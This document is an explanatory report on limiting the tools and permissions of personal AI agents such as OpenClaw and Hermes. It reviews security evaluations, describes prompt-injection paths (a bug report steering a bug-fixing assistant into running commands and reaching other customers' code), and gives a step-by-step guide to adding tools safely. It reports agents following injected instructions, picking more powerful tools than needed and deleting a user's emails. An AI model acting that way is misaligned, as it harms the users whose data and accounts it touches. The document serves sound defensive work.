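*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenClaw with five commercial products built on it. Each system was given 205 test cases covering 13 stages of an attack, from scouting a network to destroying data. Most of the cases the paper describes give the agent the risky instruction directly, so they resemble an attack by a hostile guest on the allowlist more than one hidden in an email.

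Overall success ranged from 16.0% for MaxClaw to 54.9% for QClaw. OpenClaw itself, running GPT-5.4 mini, carried out 40 of the 205. But 26 of those 40 were attempts to gather information, such as reading the machine's network settings or finding files that contain passwords. In the other categories, which include stealing credentials and sending data out, it carried out 14 of 162, or about 9%.

Whether the 26 count as harm depends on who asked. An owner troubleshooting a home network would want the agent to read the network settings, but a model can't reliably distinguish that owner from a guest preparing an attack. A rule that denies guests terminal access doesn't depend on how the request is worded.

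The study also offers indirect evidence that the software around a model matters. With the same model, Kimi K2.5, OpenClaw carried out 1 of 12 attempts to spread to other machines, while Moonshot AI's KimiClaw carried out 8. The researchers suspect that KimiClaw links tools more readily and has looser controls. This explanation is uncertain because the two products differ in many ways and the order reversed for stolen credentials, where OpenClaw carried out 4 of 14 attempts and KimiClaw 2.

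### Why the rates vary so much

Other tests give very different figures. According to *LITMUS*, Hermes with the model DeepSeek-v3.2 carried out 75.5% of a set of undisguised harmful requests. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) ran 500 injection attacks on each of four models in each of two working modes. More than 90% succeeded against GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash when those models chose their actions one step at a time. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) report in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* that *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) put OpenClaw through 47 attack scenarios, and that OpenClaw's defences stopped an average of 17%.

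None of these numbers is a general success rate, and averaging them would not produce one, because each depends on which attacks the researchers wrote, how cautious the model was and what they counted. The results also differ on whether stronger models are safer. In the false-memory study, the strongest model resisted best, while *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* found highly capable models easier to manipulate because they follow complicated instructions well. This makes it risky for an operator to leave every tool on and rely on the model alone.

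The IBM penetration tests show one complete path from influencing the model to doing harm. They don't give a rate, because their purpose was to find out whether an attack was possible at all. In the bug-fixing assistant, text in a bug report influenced the model, and the restricted terminal ran the resulting command. Eykholt and colleagues then opened a connection from the assistant's container to their own server. From the container, they could also reach cloud storage that held copies of other customers' code. The company's monitoring didn't flag any of this, since the activity came from a trusted internal service. The testers had access to the source code and worked on an isolated copy of the system, so the tests did no actual harm.

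### Giving each subagent its own permissions

To test whether restriction works, researchers have to keep the model, tasks and attacks the same and change only what the agent may do. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) did this in *Authority Is Not a String* with CapScope, a system they built on the open-source programming agent Pi. Eykholt and colleagues list Pi as OpenClaw's default agent as of February 2026. Pi had four tools, one each for reading files, writing files, editing files and running commands.

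In their experiment, one agent coordinated the repair of a faulty program. A "runner" subagent ran the tests, a "patcher" changed the code, and a "verifier" ran the tests again. CapScope controlled them in four steps:

1. Before any agent opens a file, a separate model call receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the job will need.
2. Ordinary code checks the prediction and turns it into a fixed list of permissions for the whole job. The list is stored outside the model's context, so nothing the agents read later can add to it.
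3. When the coordinating agent starts a subagent, it asks for the permissions that the subtask needs. The software grants only those that fall within the list for the whole job.
4. Before every tool call, the software checks the permissions of the subagent that made the call, and blocks the call if none of them covers it.

Each permission is a pair (e, φ), where e is a kind of action (read, write or run) and φ is a test that the call's values must pass, such as "the file is inside this folder". A call with values a goes ahead only if the subagent holds a permission (e, φ) where e matches the call's kind of action and φ(a) is true. A permission (e, φ′) passed to a subagent must be at least as narrow as some permission (e, φ) on the job's list, meaning that φ(a) is true whenever φ′(a) is.

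Suppose the test output contains a forged notice telling the agent to replace a security key in the source code. The runner subagent reads the notice and may try to follow it, but the software blocks the change because the runner can only read and run tests. The patcher subagent could make the change, but it hasn't read the notice.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several popular frameworks for building agents and found that they let developers choose which tools a model receives but by default skip step 4, authorising each call.

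### What the restriction changed

Bouras and colleagues compared CapScope with three looser arrangements, using the model qwen3.5-flash. They gave it five small repair jobs and hid the malicious instruction in one of five places, such as a source comment or the test output. They ran each combination three times, making 75 runs per arrangement and 300 in all. They counted an attack as successful if it left a particular marker on the disk, and a repair as successful if the tests passed at the end.

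| Arrangement | Attacks carried out | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| A standard list of forbidden files and commands | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One list of permissions per job, shared by all the agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| Separate permissions for each subagent (CapScope) | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The standard list of forbidden actions stopped almost none of the attacks, because they used ordinary actions like changing a project file. The shared list of allowed actions did better but still let through 33 attacks. It had to include everything any of the agents needed, so the runner could write to the source code only because the patcher had to.

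Under CapScope, the model still proposed the malicious action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the software allowed it in only 3. A restriction on tools should work this way, blocking malicious actions even when the model proposes them. The experiment is weaker evidence about harm, because it used a marker in place of real damage. All three successful attacks came through the project's `AGENTS.md` file. Such attacks succeeded when a subagent had received broader permissions than it needed, or when the malicious text had influenced which permissions the coordinating agent asked for.

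CapScope completed four fewer repairs than the unrestricted agents, a small gap that could be due to chance. Only two of its seven failures happened because the prediction in step 1 left out a permission the job needed. In two others, the runner worked out the right fix but it never reached the patcher. In the last three, the code was repaired but the run hit its time limit.

The effect on time was larger. The average more than doubled, partly because the model often kept retrying a blocked action and no person was there to tell it to stop.

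The evaluation covered five small Python repairs with one model, and an owner's requests on Telegram are much more varied. CapScope also doesn't keep data secret, because permitted search commands can read files outside a subagent's folders. The test program runs whatever code the project contains, so Bouras and colleagues still recommend a sandbox.

A Hermes subagent inherits its parent's tool groups, so it resembles the shared list that let through 33 attacks. OpenClaw advises having a separate agent with few tools read untrusted text. This is closer to CapScope, as long as that agent can't get a more powerful one to act for it.

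### Rules that change during a task

Nobody can tell at the start what a personal assistant's task will need, a problem that code repair mostly avoids. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to do whatever is on the to-do list in Alice's email. At first the agent needs only to find that email. It then learns from the list that it must also summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account.

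In Progent, a model writes the first rules from the user's request. A rule can limit the values passed to a tool as well as the tool itself, so it might allow Slack messages only to the user. After each tool result, the model may propose new rules, and a logic program checks whether they allow anything the old ones didn't. If they do, somebody has to approve them; otherwise Progent applies them at once.

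Now one of the recent emails contains a request to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call. But this request and Alice's to-do list both arrived as text in emails, and the logic program can't determine which of them the user wants. It can only prevent new permissions from taking effect unnoticed.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving email, calendars, banking, travel and Slack. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On a second set, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

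In these tests the software approved every new permission automatically, to imitate a careless user. The low rates therefore come mostly from the model rarely proposing bad rules, and less from the approval step. When a person playing a security-conscious user reviewed the rules, the rate on AgentDojo fell to zero. An ordinary owner would probably do worse, given how often people in other experiments approved dangerous requests. Still, only 6% of rule changes needed approval, so the owner would be asked far less often than if every risky action required a prompt.

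The same benchmark included a simpler defence that is close to the usual advice. Before each task, a model picked the tools that the task needed, and the software removed the rest. With this defence, more attacks succeeded than with Progent, and the agent completed fewer legitimate tasks. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the defence only being able to keep or remove whole tools. If a task involves emailing Anna, the agent must keep the email tool, which can also email an attacker. If the model wrongly removes the tool, the task fails.

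Progent's tests also left out two AgentDojo attacks in which a malicious review steers the agent to a different but legitimate hotel. The researchers considered these unrealistic as prompt injections. They still show how a permitted action can cause harm, because the agent uses the right tool to book a real hotel. A limit on tools would help only if the user had already named the hotel.

### How much useful work restriction costs

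How much these restrictions reduce an agent's ability to complete tasks depends heavily on the design. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) reports that its own system of enforced rules completed as many tasks as an unprotected agent, while an older design that isolates apps from one another lost up to 34% in tasks that combined several tools. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) describes a system that hides risky tools until a task needs them and the user has authorised them. In the paper's tests, this stopped every targeted attempt to trigger a high-risk tool without preventing authorised work. This holds only if the record of what the user authorised comes from a source that an attacker can't write to.

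*PRISM* (2026) identifies which tools a job needs by measuring how much the chance of finishing a task drops when a tool is missing. Its reduced sets of permissions were 78.3% smaller, and agents using them completed 78.2% of tasks. Exposure, measured as what a misused agent could reach (the study's "blast radius"), shrank to 15.9% of its size under full access. This doesn't measure how many attacks would have worked.

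### When the model picks the stronger tool

Restricting an agent's tools can matter even without an attacker. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an experiment with 544 scenarios in which a less powerful tool would have been enough. Six of the 11 agents chose a more powerful one in over 30% of cases. An operator who installs a read-only calendar plugin but leaves terminal access enabled therefore can't count on the agent using the plugin.

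Training can reduce agents' use of excess access. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), researchers rewarded a small model for finishing tasks without using more access than it needed. Cases of excess access fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and the share of tasks completed safely rose from 64% to 98%. The software still allows excess access after this training, and according to the paper, the training doesn't replace permission checks or sandboxes.

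### What has happened in real use

The people involved have described two incidents: the home-directory listing, which is in the project's own documentation, and the deletion of Summer Yue's emails. Neither involved an attacker. In both, the agent had permission to do what it did, and a narrower set of tools would have prevented it.

Much of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. Zheng and colleagues present the flaw CVE-2026-25253 as a risk that has led to actual incidents, but they only describe how an attacker could take over an OpenClaw installation if its owner clicked a malicious link. They don't name anyone this happened to. They also describe an agent that deleted old mail when asked to organise it, but don't give a date or name the person affected. The story is plausible, but readers can't check it or tell whether it is a separate case.

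Tool settings would have made no difference in one real attack. In early 2026, somebody stole the publishing credentials for Axios, a code library that OpenClaw installations used, and released a malicious version. It ran during installation, so the attacker didn't have to fool a model, and no tool policy applied. The evidence that it ran on affected machines comes from the security company OneSEC.

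Large counts need the most care. Wang, Ba and colleagues repeat a figure from Cisco that 26% of about 31,000 published skills contained at least one vulnerability. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone might exploit, so this figure doesn't measure how many skills were malicious or how many people were harmed. Counts can also differ greatly depending on the scanner. In a study of 67,453 skill submissions that Zheng and colleagues cite, only one of three scanners had flagged more than 80% of the suspicious skills, and all three agreed on just 0.69%. The scanners look for different things, such as bundled malware or risky instructions, so low agreement doesn't prove that any of them is wrong.

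Figures can also change meaning as people repeat them. Wang, Tu and colleagues write that OpenClaw has over 220,000 deployed instances, but the title of the article they cite refers to 220,000 instances exposed to the internet, which is a different claim. Neither figure measures how many instances attackers broke into.

### Chat attacks on agents with few tools

*LivePI* (2026) is the test that comes closest to a personal agent in a busy chat. It plants malicious instructions in group chats on Telegram, Slack and WhatsApp, as well as in email and web content, and uses OpenClaw version 2026.3.24. But its agent is about as powerful as such an agent can be, with a terminal, file access, a browser, a working email account and a cryptocurrency wallet it can spend from.

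The evidence doesn't include the same attack on an agent with few tools. A direct test would forward the same malicious messages to one version of OpenClaw under the `messaging` and `coding` profiles, and record how often the model followed the malicious instructions, how often the software ran the call and what damage resulted. It would also need a few weeks of ordinary requests to count how many failed for lack of a tool. Based on the experiments with CapScope and Progent, the `messaging` profile would probably stop most attacks that need a terminal. Those experiments provide little evidence about attacks that need only the tools this profile keeps, such as a request to pass on a private conversation.

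Researchers also haven't agreed on how to measure the inconvenience. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of permission systems, finds no agreed criteria for judging them. It recommends measuring wrongly refused actions, delays and the work left to the user, as well as the attacks prevented. CapScope's experiment recorded delays and failed repairs, but it turned off human approval, so it can't show how many questions an owner would have to answer.

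## Which tools should be on at first, and when should another be added?

Someone installing an agent hasn't yet seen it fail at anything, so the agent often starts with whichever tools the project enables by default. OpenClaw changed this default twice in March 2026.

### OpenClaw's two defaults

In version 2026.3.2, OpenClaw's setup began giving new local installations the `messaging` profile, which had no file or command tools. OpenClaw (2026) listed this as a breaking change in the release notes, and the setup guide said file and command tools should be opt-in.

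Complaints followed within days. CoClaw's *When OpenClaw Learned to Say 'No'* (2026), an article on a third-party website, dates the change to 3 March and collects reactions up to 6 March from Reddit and community help channels. When people asked the agent to inspect a file or run a command, it explained what to do instead of doing it. In one GitHub report, an agent had lost the tools for running commands and for reading and writing files. In another, a user asked for a file in the workspace and learned that the reading tool wasn't available.

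OpenClaw then made `coding` the default. In the changelog entry, *fix*, the project described the change as "restoring file/runtime tools for fresh local installs". The revised setup guide added that new installations could keep these tools without the unrestricted `full` profile. OpenClaw's *Onboarding (macOS App)* already listed `coding` as the default in version 2026.3.13-1, so the stricter default probably lasted less than two weeks.

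OpenClaw's documentation still listed `coding` as the default profile in September 2026. That is the last confirmed date, because the tool policy page no longer included the sentence about the default by late October. On a side branch of the code, OpenClaw also tried asking the operator to choose a profile during setup. The setup documented in May didn't include this question.

The reversal restored tools but kept the limits on senders. Setup still restricted direct messages on Telegram and WhatsApp to an allowlist of senders and gave each sender a separate session. These limits rarely interfere with an owner's use of the agent, whereas a missing file tool can disrupt it on the first day.

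The complaints are good evidence that some people expect a personal agent to work with files and commands immediately. They don't show how many people expect this, because satisfied users had little reason to post. CoClaw's commentary suggests that experienced users changed the setting and carried on, while new users might have decided within ten minutes that the agent couldn't do anything. This is plausible, but CoClaw didn't measure it.

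The episode provides no evidence about which default was safer. OpenClaw's stated reasons for the reversal were about missing tools. The project didn't compare attacks or accidents under the two profiles, and two weeks would have been too short for a useful comparison.

In the discussion of the first GitHub report, users suggested switching from `messaging` to `coding` as a workaround. This worked, but someone who only wanted to read a file would also get the terminal, code execution and scheduling. As of October 2026, adding `read` through the `alsoAllow` setting would be enough to read a file.

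### Start narrow, or start useful inside a sandbox?

The March complaints partly support starting with few tools. Saltzer and Schroeder predicted that people would notice a missing permission, and OpenClaw's users identified the missing tools within three days. An unneeded terminal tool could have stayed on for years without anyone reporting it.

A short tool list is also easier to check. Four tools form six pairs, which an operator can review one by one. The 39 tools in the October `coding` profile form 741 pairs. Most are harmless, but the operator has to find the ones that aren't.

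In its *Case Study* (2026) on deploying OpenClaw, Singapore's technology and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), accepts that an assistant needs broad access to be helpful. But it wants users to take on the resulting risk as "an intentional decision", not because they overlooked a default setting.

The best argument for starting with more tools is that people who meet too many refusals may turn everything on. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent with every tool on its owner's machine causes 100 units of damage a year on average, a sandboxed agent causes 30 and a narrow one causes 5. If a share *q* of the people given the narrow agent switch everything on, their average damage is

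100*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 + 95*q*.

The narrow default then does less damage than the sandbox only if *q* is below 25/95, or about 26%. Some people would also turn the sandbox off, which would raise that threshold. The disagreement depends heavily on *q*, but the March complaints aren't enough to determine its value.

Help Net Security's *Wirken* (2026) describes an open-source gateway that lets an agent do useful work in a sandbox from the start. Wirken runs shell commands in a temporary container with no network access, and doesn't run them if the container isn't available. The agent can read without approval. The first time the agent tries to change something, Wirken asks for approval and remembers the answer, but it asks every time before the agent deletes something, installs something or touches credentials.

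This design doesn't remove the problem of refusals. Wirken's sandbox needs Docker, so users without Docker can't run shell commands. A single setting turns the sandbox off, and the gateway then only shows a warning at startup. In a shared chat, one person's approval for a change covers everyone until it expires.

Nous Research takes a similar approach in its cautious starting configuration for Hermes, which doesn't remove any tools. With this configuration, Hermes runs commands in a Docker container without passing in any secrets, asks the owner about flagged commands, and has checkpoints turned on.

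OpenClaw's October overview recommends starting most agents with the built-in tools and removing some only if the agent needs fewer. But OpenClaw's hardened baseline starts with few tools and has the operator re-enable others for trusted agents. The best argument for either approach doesn't support the `coding` default, because it turns on the terminal but leaves the sandbox and command approvals off.

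The choice also depends on who is making it. A project's maintainers have to consider users who will never open the settings file, and a good sandbox may protect those users better than a narrow profile they will soon replace. An operator who knows how to add a single tool loses little by starting with a narrow profile.

### How to add one tool

An operator can use the same procedure for each addition:

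1. **Start from a request that failed.** Check with `/tools` that a tool was really missing, since the model may have refused or misunderstood. For a job that comes up once a year, the owner may prefer to do it by hand.
2. **Find the narrowest grant that would have worked.** This might be one tool instead of a profile, one folder instead of the whole disk, or a login that can read but not delete.
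3. **Check who can message the agent in that chat.** When an open chat has tools enabled, OpenClaw advises restricting the senders first, then the tools and sandbox.
4. **Work out what the tool adds to those already on.** In particular, check whether it completes the lethal trifecta or lets the agent write something that another program will run.
5. **Test what should work and what shouldn't.** Repeat the failed request, then ask for something just outside the new grant.
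6. **Set a review date.** Record the original request with it, so that someone can later judge whether the tool is still needed.
7. **Remove the tool if nobody needs it.** Also remove any logins, approvals and scheduled jobs that came with it.

IMDA recommends negative tests, such as asking for a file that the agent shouldn't be able to open, because a policy may not take effect. In one of its examples, the container's own network settings prevent an operator's network restriction from working. IMDA also suggests testing approvals with a request such as "clean up the folder". The agent should show a preview and wait, and the operator should check what happens after both a refusal and an approval.

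### From reminders to running code

Suppose an owner wants an OpenClaw assistant that starts with reminders and gradually takes on other work. Only the owner can message it, in private Telegram chats. The table uses OpenClaw's tool names and settings as of October 2026. It divides the work among three agents, for reasons explained in the second step.

| Step | Agent and tools | What a message can newly cause |
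|---|---|---|
| Reminders | Diary agent: `session_status`, `cron` | An agent run that starts later |
| Web research | Research agent: `session_status`, `web_search`, with `web_fetch` only if needed | Searches that send out a query and bring in strangers' text |
| Notes | Diary agent: the same tools plus `read` for one folder | Private notes entering the model's context and the chat |
| Running code | Code agent: `session_status`, `code_execution` | Programs that run on xAI's servers |

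Suppose the first request is "Remind me on Monday to call the dentist." The operator starts from the `minimal` profile, adds `cron` through `alsoAllow` and denies `gateway`, which the profile includes for maintenance. The agent doesn't need the `message` tool, because its ordinary replies already go to the owner's chat. This leaves the agent with two tools, compared with 13 under the hardened baseline.

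This step adds a risk because the scheduler can create jobs that run commands. The operator can prevent this with `tools.gatewayPolicy`, which limits the whole installation. The policy permits `session_status` and the scheduler, restricts the scheduler to listing, adding and removing jobs, and sets `allowCommandJobs` to false. A separate setting, `cron.triggers.enabled: false`, blocks script jobs. To test this setup, the owner asks for a reminder in two minutes and then for a nightly command. The reminder should arrive, and OpenClaw should reject the command job.

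**Web research.** The diary agent then fails to answer "When does the swimming pool open on Sunday?" The narrowest permission that would help is `web_search`. Page fetching can stay off until the search extracts turn out not to contain an answer, because fetching lets the model put private details into a web address.

If the operator added search to the diary agent, a malicious search result could lead the model to schedule a recurring job. OpenClaw advises denying the scheduler to any agent that handles untrusted content. The operator therefore creates a research agent with its own chat and no scheduler. The operator must also permit `web_search` in the installation-wide policy, which requires a restart, but each agent's own list still limits which tools it can use.

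**Notes.** Next, the owner asks, "What's on my packing list?" The diary agent can have `read` because it has no web tools. If the research agent could fetch web pages, giving it `read` as well would complete the lethal trifecta.

The operator puts the notes inside the diary agent's workspace and sets `tools.fs.workspaceOnly` to true. Without this limit, `read` could open files elsewhere, including the one where OpenClaw's setup stored model keys in plain text by default as of May 2026. To test the limit, the operator asks the agent for the packing list and then for a harmless file outside the workspace.

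The agent may still fail to answer "Which notes mention the boiler?" because OpenClaw's file group has no separate search tool. An index note listing each file and its subject is a simpler solution than enabling the terminal for its search commands, because the agent can read the note with the tool it already has.

Letting the agent save new notes is riskier than letting it read old ones. The workspace also contains `AGENTS.md`, which holds the agent's standing instructions. If the agent could write to the whole workspace, a malicious article pasted into the chat could get it to change those instructions. The operator could instead run the file tools in a sandbox with `workspaceAccess` set to `none` and mount only the notes folder. The agent could still overwrite a note, so the folder needs a backup. The operator also has to check that the sandbox's own tool list still permits the scheduler.

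**Running code.** Finally, the owner wants a chart of three years of electricity readings. The narrowest tool that can do this is `code_execution`, which runs on xAI's servers. It can't open local files, so the owner pastes the readings into the code agent's chat and accepts that xAI receives them.

Some jobs need a program on the owner's machine. The next grant would be `exec` in a sandbox with no network access and only a folder of copied files mounted. Outside a sandbox, OpenClaw has five command modes, according to an undated page:

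| `tools.exec.mode` | What happens to a command on the host machine |
|---|---|
| `deny` | OpenClaw blocks it |
| `allowlist` | It runs only if it is on the list of known commands |
| `ask` | A person has to approve each new kind of command |
| `auto` | An automatic review comes before any question to a person |
| `full` | It runs without the ordinary approval prompt, if the machine's own approval settings also allow this |

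Giving the code agent a terminal on the host would undo much of the separation set up in the earlier steps. The agent would run under the same account as the others, so a command could read the notes folder or edit the other agents' settings. If the owner needs a host terminal, it should run under a separate operating-system account, preferably on another machine.

Adding the same tools in Hermes requires different precautions. The operator has to narrow the scheduler's tool list as well as Telegram's, and needs a container or similar limit to confine reading to one folder of notes. Letting the agent save notes also gives it more power than in OpenClaw, because file writing and scheduling together are enough to let a Hermes agent run code.

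### Separate agents for separate jobs

IMDA recommends using several agents with narrow roles rather than a single all-powerful one, such as one agent for calendar scheduling and another for coding. Each agent can then have a short tool list, even if the owner's requests together require many tools.

In OpenClaw, giving two agents different tools doesn't fully separate them if they also have the session tools. By default, an unsandboxed agent can read even a sandboxed agent's conversations. The three agents in the example avoid this because none has the session tools. An operator who adds those tools should also restrict session visibility and turn off messaging between agents.

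OpenClaw has a setting that lets an agent request help only from named agents. The requesting agent receives the reply but can't access the other agent's history. The reply can still contain a stranger's instruction, as can any text the owner copies from the research chat into the diary chat.

Separate agents are also less convenient. The owner has to remember which chat handles which job, and a request like "Find a dentist and remind me to call" takes two messages. For two low-risk jobs that use nearly the same tools, one agent may be better.

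### Skills, plugins and tool servers

The worked example uses only built-in tools. Other additions bring in someone else's text or code, so the operator has to consider the author as well as the tool.

| Addition | What it brings | What tool policy can limit |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Instructions, sometimes with scripts | The tools the model can use to follow the instructions or run the scripts |
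| Plugin | Code that runs inside the gateway, often with new tools | Whether the model can call the plugin's tools, but not the plugin's own code |
| Tool server (MCP) | A separate program or online service that supplies tools | Whether the model can call the server's tools, but not the server's own code |

A skill is the easiest of the three to contain. It doesn't grant a tool, so the agent normally needs a terminal or code execution to run a malicious script in a skill. In the false-memory study, the most cautious model ran every malicious script hidden in a skill. An operator who installs skills from strangers therefore has good reason to keep the terminal off.

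According to IMDA, the security company Koi Security had found 341 malicious skills on the public marketplace ClawHub by 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February. These figures count published skills, not installations or victims. Trend Micro, another security company, reported that some skills posing as video downloaders, cryptocurrency trackers and Google Workspace tools distributed software that steals data from Apple users.

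IMDA advises using only skills that have inspectable source code, a known publisher or verifiable evidence of how they were built. It treats a skill as riskier if nobody has maintained it recently or if it requests more permissions than its stated purpose requires. For example, a skill that formats recipes shouldn't need access to an email account.

A plugin requires more trust because OpenClaw runs it in the same process as the gateway. If the operator denies all of a plugin's tools, the model can't call them, but the plugin's code can still run. OpenClaw recommends installing an exact version, inspecting its code first and listing the permitted plugins in `plugins.allow`.

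According to an undated OpenClaw page, OpenClaw treats ClawHub as a trusted source and shows a warning before installing a new package from elsewhere. But IMDA points out that ClawHub submissions often come from users and may not be rigorously checked. Given the number of malicious skills found on ClawHub, an operator should apply IMDA's criteria to its packages too.

OpenClaw doesn't automatically block dangerous code during installation, but an operator can use `security.installPolicy` to run their own checking program on each new skill or plugin. The program can allow the installation, stop it with a warning or block it. The operator can override a warning after reviewing it, but not a block. The program could enforce a rule such as accepting plugins only from a short list of publishers.

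The `coding` and `messaging` profiles allow tools from every tool server, which makes it easy to grant too much access. The diary, research and code agents all start from `minimal`, which doesn't include those tools. The operator can then add a single server tool by name.

A gateway between the agent and its tool servers can add another check. Help Net Security's *AI Agent Gateway* (2026) describes such a program from the company Tuskira:

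1. The agent sends the gateway a key and the name of a profile with each request.
2. The gateway checks whether that profile may use the requested tool.
3. If it may, the gateway adds the real login details and forwards the request, so the agent never holds them.
4. If it may not, the gateway returns an error and records the attempt.

The check also applies to tools hidden from the model, so if a filtering mistake exposes a forbidden tool, the model still can't use it. But the operator has to tie each key to a profile, or anyone holding the key can choose any profile. The gateway is designed for programming teams and may be more than one household needs, but a login that the service itself limits to one action provides similar protection.

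### Permission creep and removal

Permission creep is the gradual build-up of access that nobody would grant all at once. In a chat agent, it can happen when the owner enables a tool for one task and forgets to turn it off. Updates can also add access, as they did when they enlarged the `messaging` profile between May and October 2026.

Updates can also change defaults. If an operator relied on OpenClaw's older, stricter default for sending between services, updating switches the installation to the looser one unless the operator has explicitly set `allowAcrossProviders` to false. Operators should therefore explicitly set any restriction they depend on, even if it matches the current default.

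Postponing updates is a poor way to avoid gaining new tools. IMDA advises updating promptly and reports that by late April 2026 the vulnerability database OpenCVE listed more than 400 flaws related to OpenClaw, including over 100 of high severity and over 10 critical. To find any tools an update has added, an operator can save the `/tools` output for each chat beforehand and compare it with the output afterwards, which takes a few minutes.

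OpenClaw also provides a command, `openclaw security audit`, that shows whether an installation has drifted from its safer defaults. The audit can flag risky settings, but it doesn't identify tools the owner no longer needs. The owner can check for those on the review date set in the procedure for adding tools, and a log of the agent's actions helps with that review. IMDA recommends moving OpenClaw's log out of the temporary folder where, as of May 2026, the computer deleted it at each restart.

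Removing a tool from the list doesn't always remove everything that came with it. After taking an email tool away from an agent, for example, the operator should also:

- revoke its login at the email provider, since other programs on the machine may be able to use it
- delete scheduled jobs that depended on it
- delete any "always allow" approvals for commands that used it
- check the agent's memory for instructions about sending mail
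- uninstall the plugin or disconnect the server that supplied it

Temporary access is easier to remove if it is never added to the permanent settings. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* describes permission modes that apply to one session. In a read-only session, OpenClaw withholds its file-changing tools and blocks terminal commands. An owner could keep most sessions read-only and use a less restricted one for a particular job.

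If something has gone wrong, the operator needs to do more than remove the tool. IMDA recommends restoring the agent's whole environment from a known good copy, because a restart can leave the cause in place. If the agent could reach online storage, long-term memory or other services, the operator may have to check and restore those too.

### Official advice compared

IMDA's case study, published on 14 May 2026, draws on the agency's existing framework for AI agents and on the experience of government agencies and companies such as Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. Its advice is therefore expert judgement, not the result of an experiment comparing tool settings.

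IMDA and the two projects all support limiting access to what a job needs, and IMDA and OpenClaw both recommend separate accounts for the agent. IMDA also wants software to enforce approval for serious actions, because a model can lose or bypass an instruction in its prompt. Summer Yue's request to "confirm before acting" had that weakness.

IMDA called OpenClaw's default configuration permissive in May, while OpenClaw called its defaults conservative in November. OpenClaw's examples, such as the pairing code for strangers and the allowlist for groups, concern who can reach the agent. IMDA was also concerned with what the agent can do once a message arrives, including opening any file that the owner's account can read. An installation can be conservative about who reaches the agent and still be permissive about what the agent can do.

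The sources disagree most about where to run an agent. IMDA advises against installing OpenClaw on a main personal or work device that contains sensitive data, and recommends a dedicated device or separate cloud instance. Nous Research, in its guide to running Hermes on a personal or work machine, says the defaults "already do most of the work" and adds further restrictions for machines with other people's data. IMDA's advice is safer for an agent with a terminal. A second computer would add less protection for the diary agent, which can only schedule reminders and read one folder.

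IMDA also warns that a basic container isn't enough without further measures, such as limits on outgoing connections. It says the same of virtual machines, but its reason, that containers share the host's kernel, applies only to containers. The advice still holds for both, because an agent with network access and the owner's logins can do damage from inside either one.

The regulator, IMDA, goes further than the projects in limiting what people should use these agents for. It advises individuals not to use OpenClaw for financial transactions or sensitive personal data. This advice would rule out paying bills and sorting tax papers, even with a carefully chosen tool list. IMDA acknowledges a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, but its case study doesn't measure how much usefulness people would lose.
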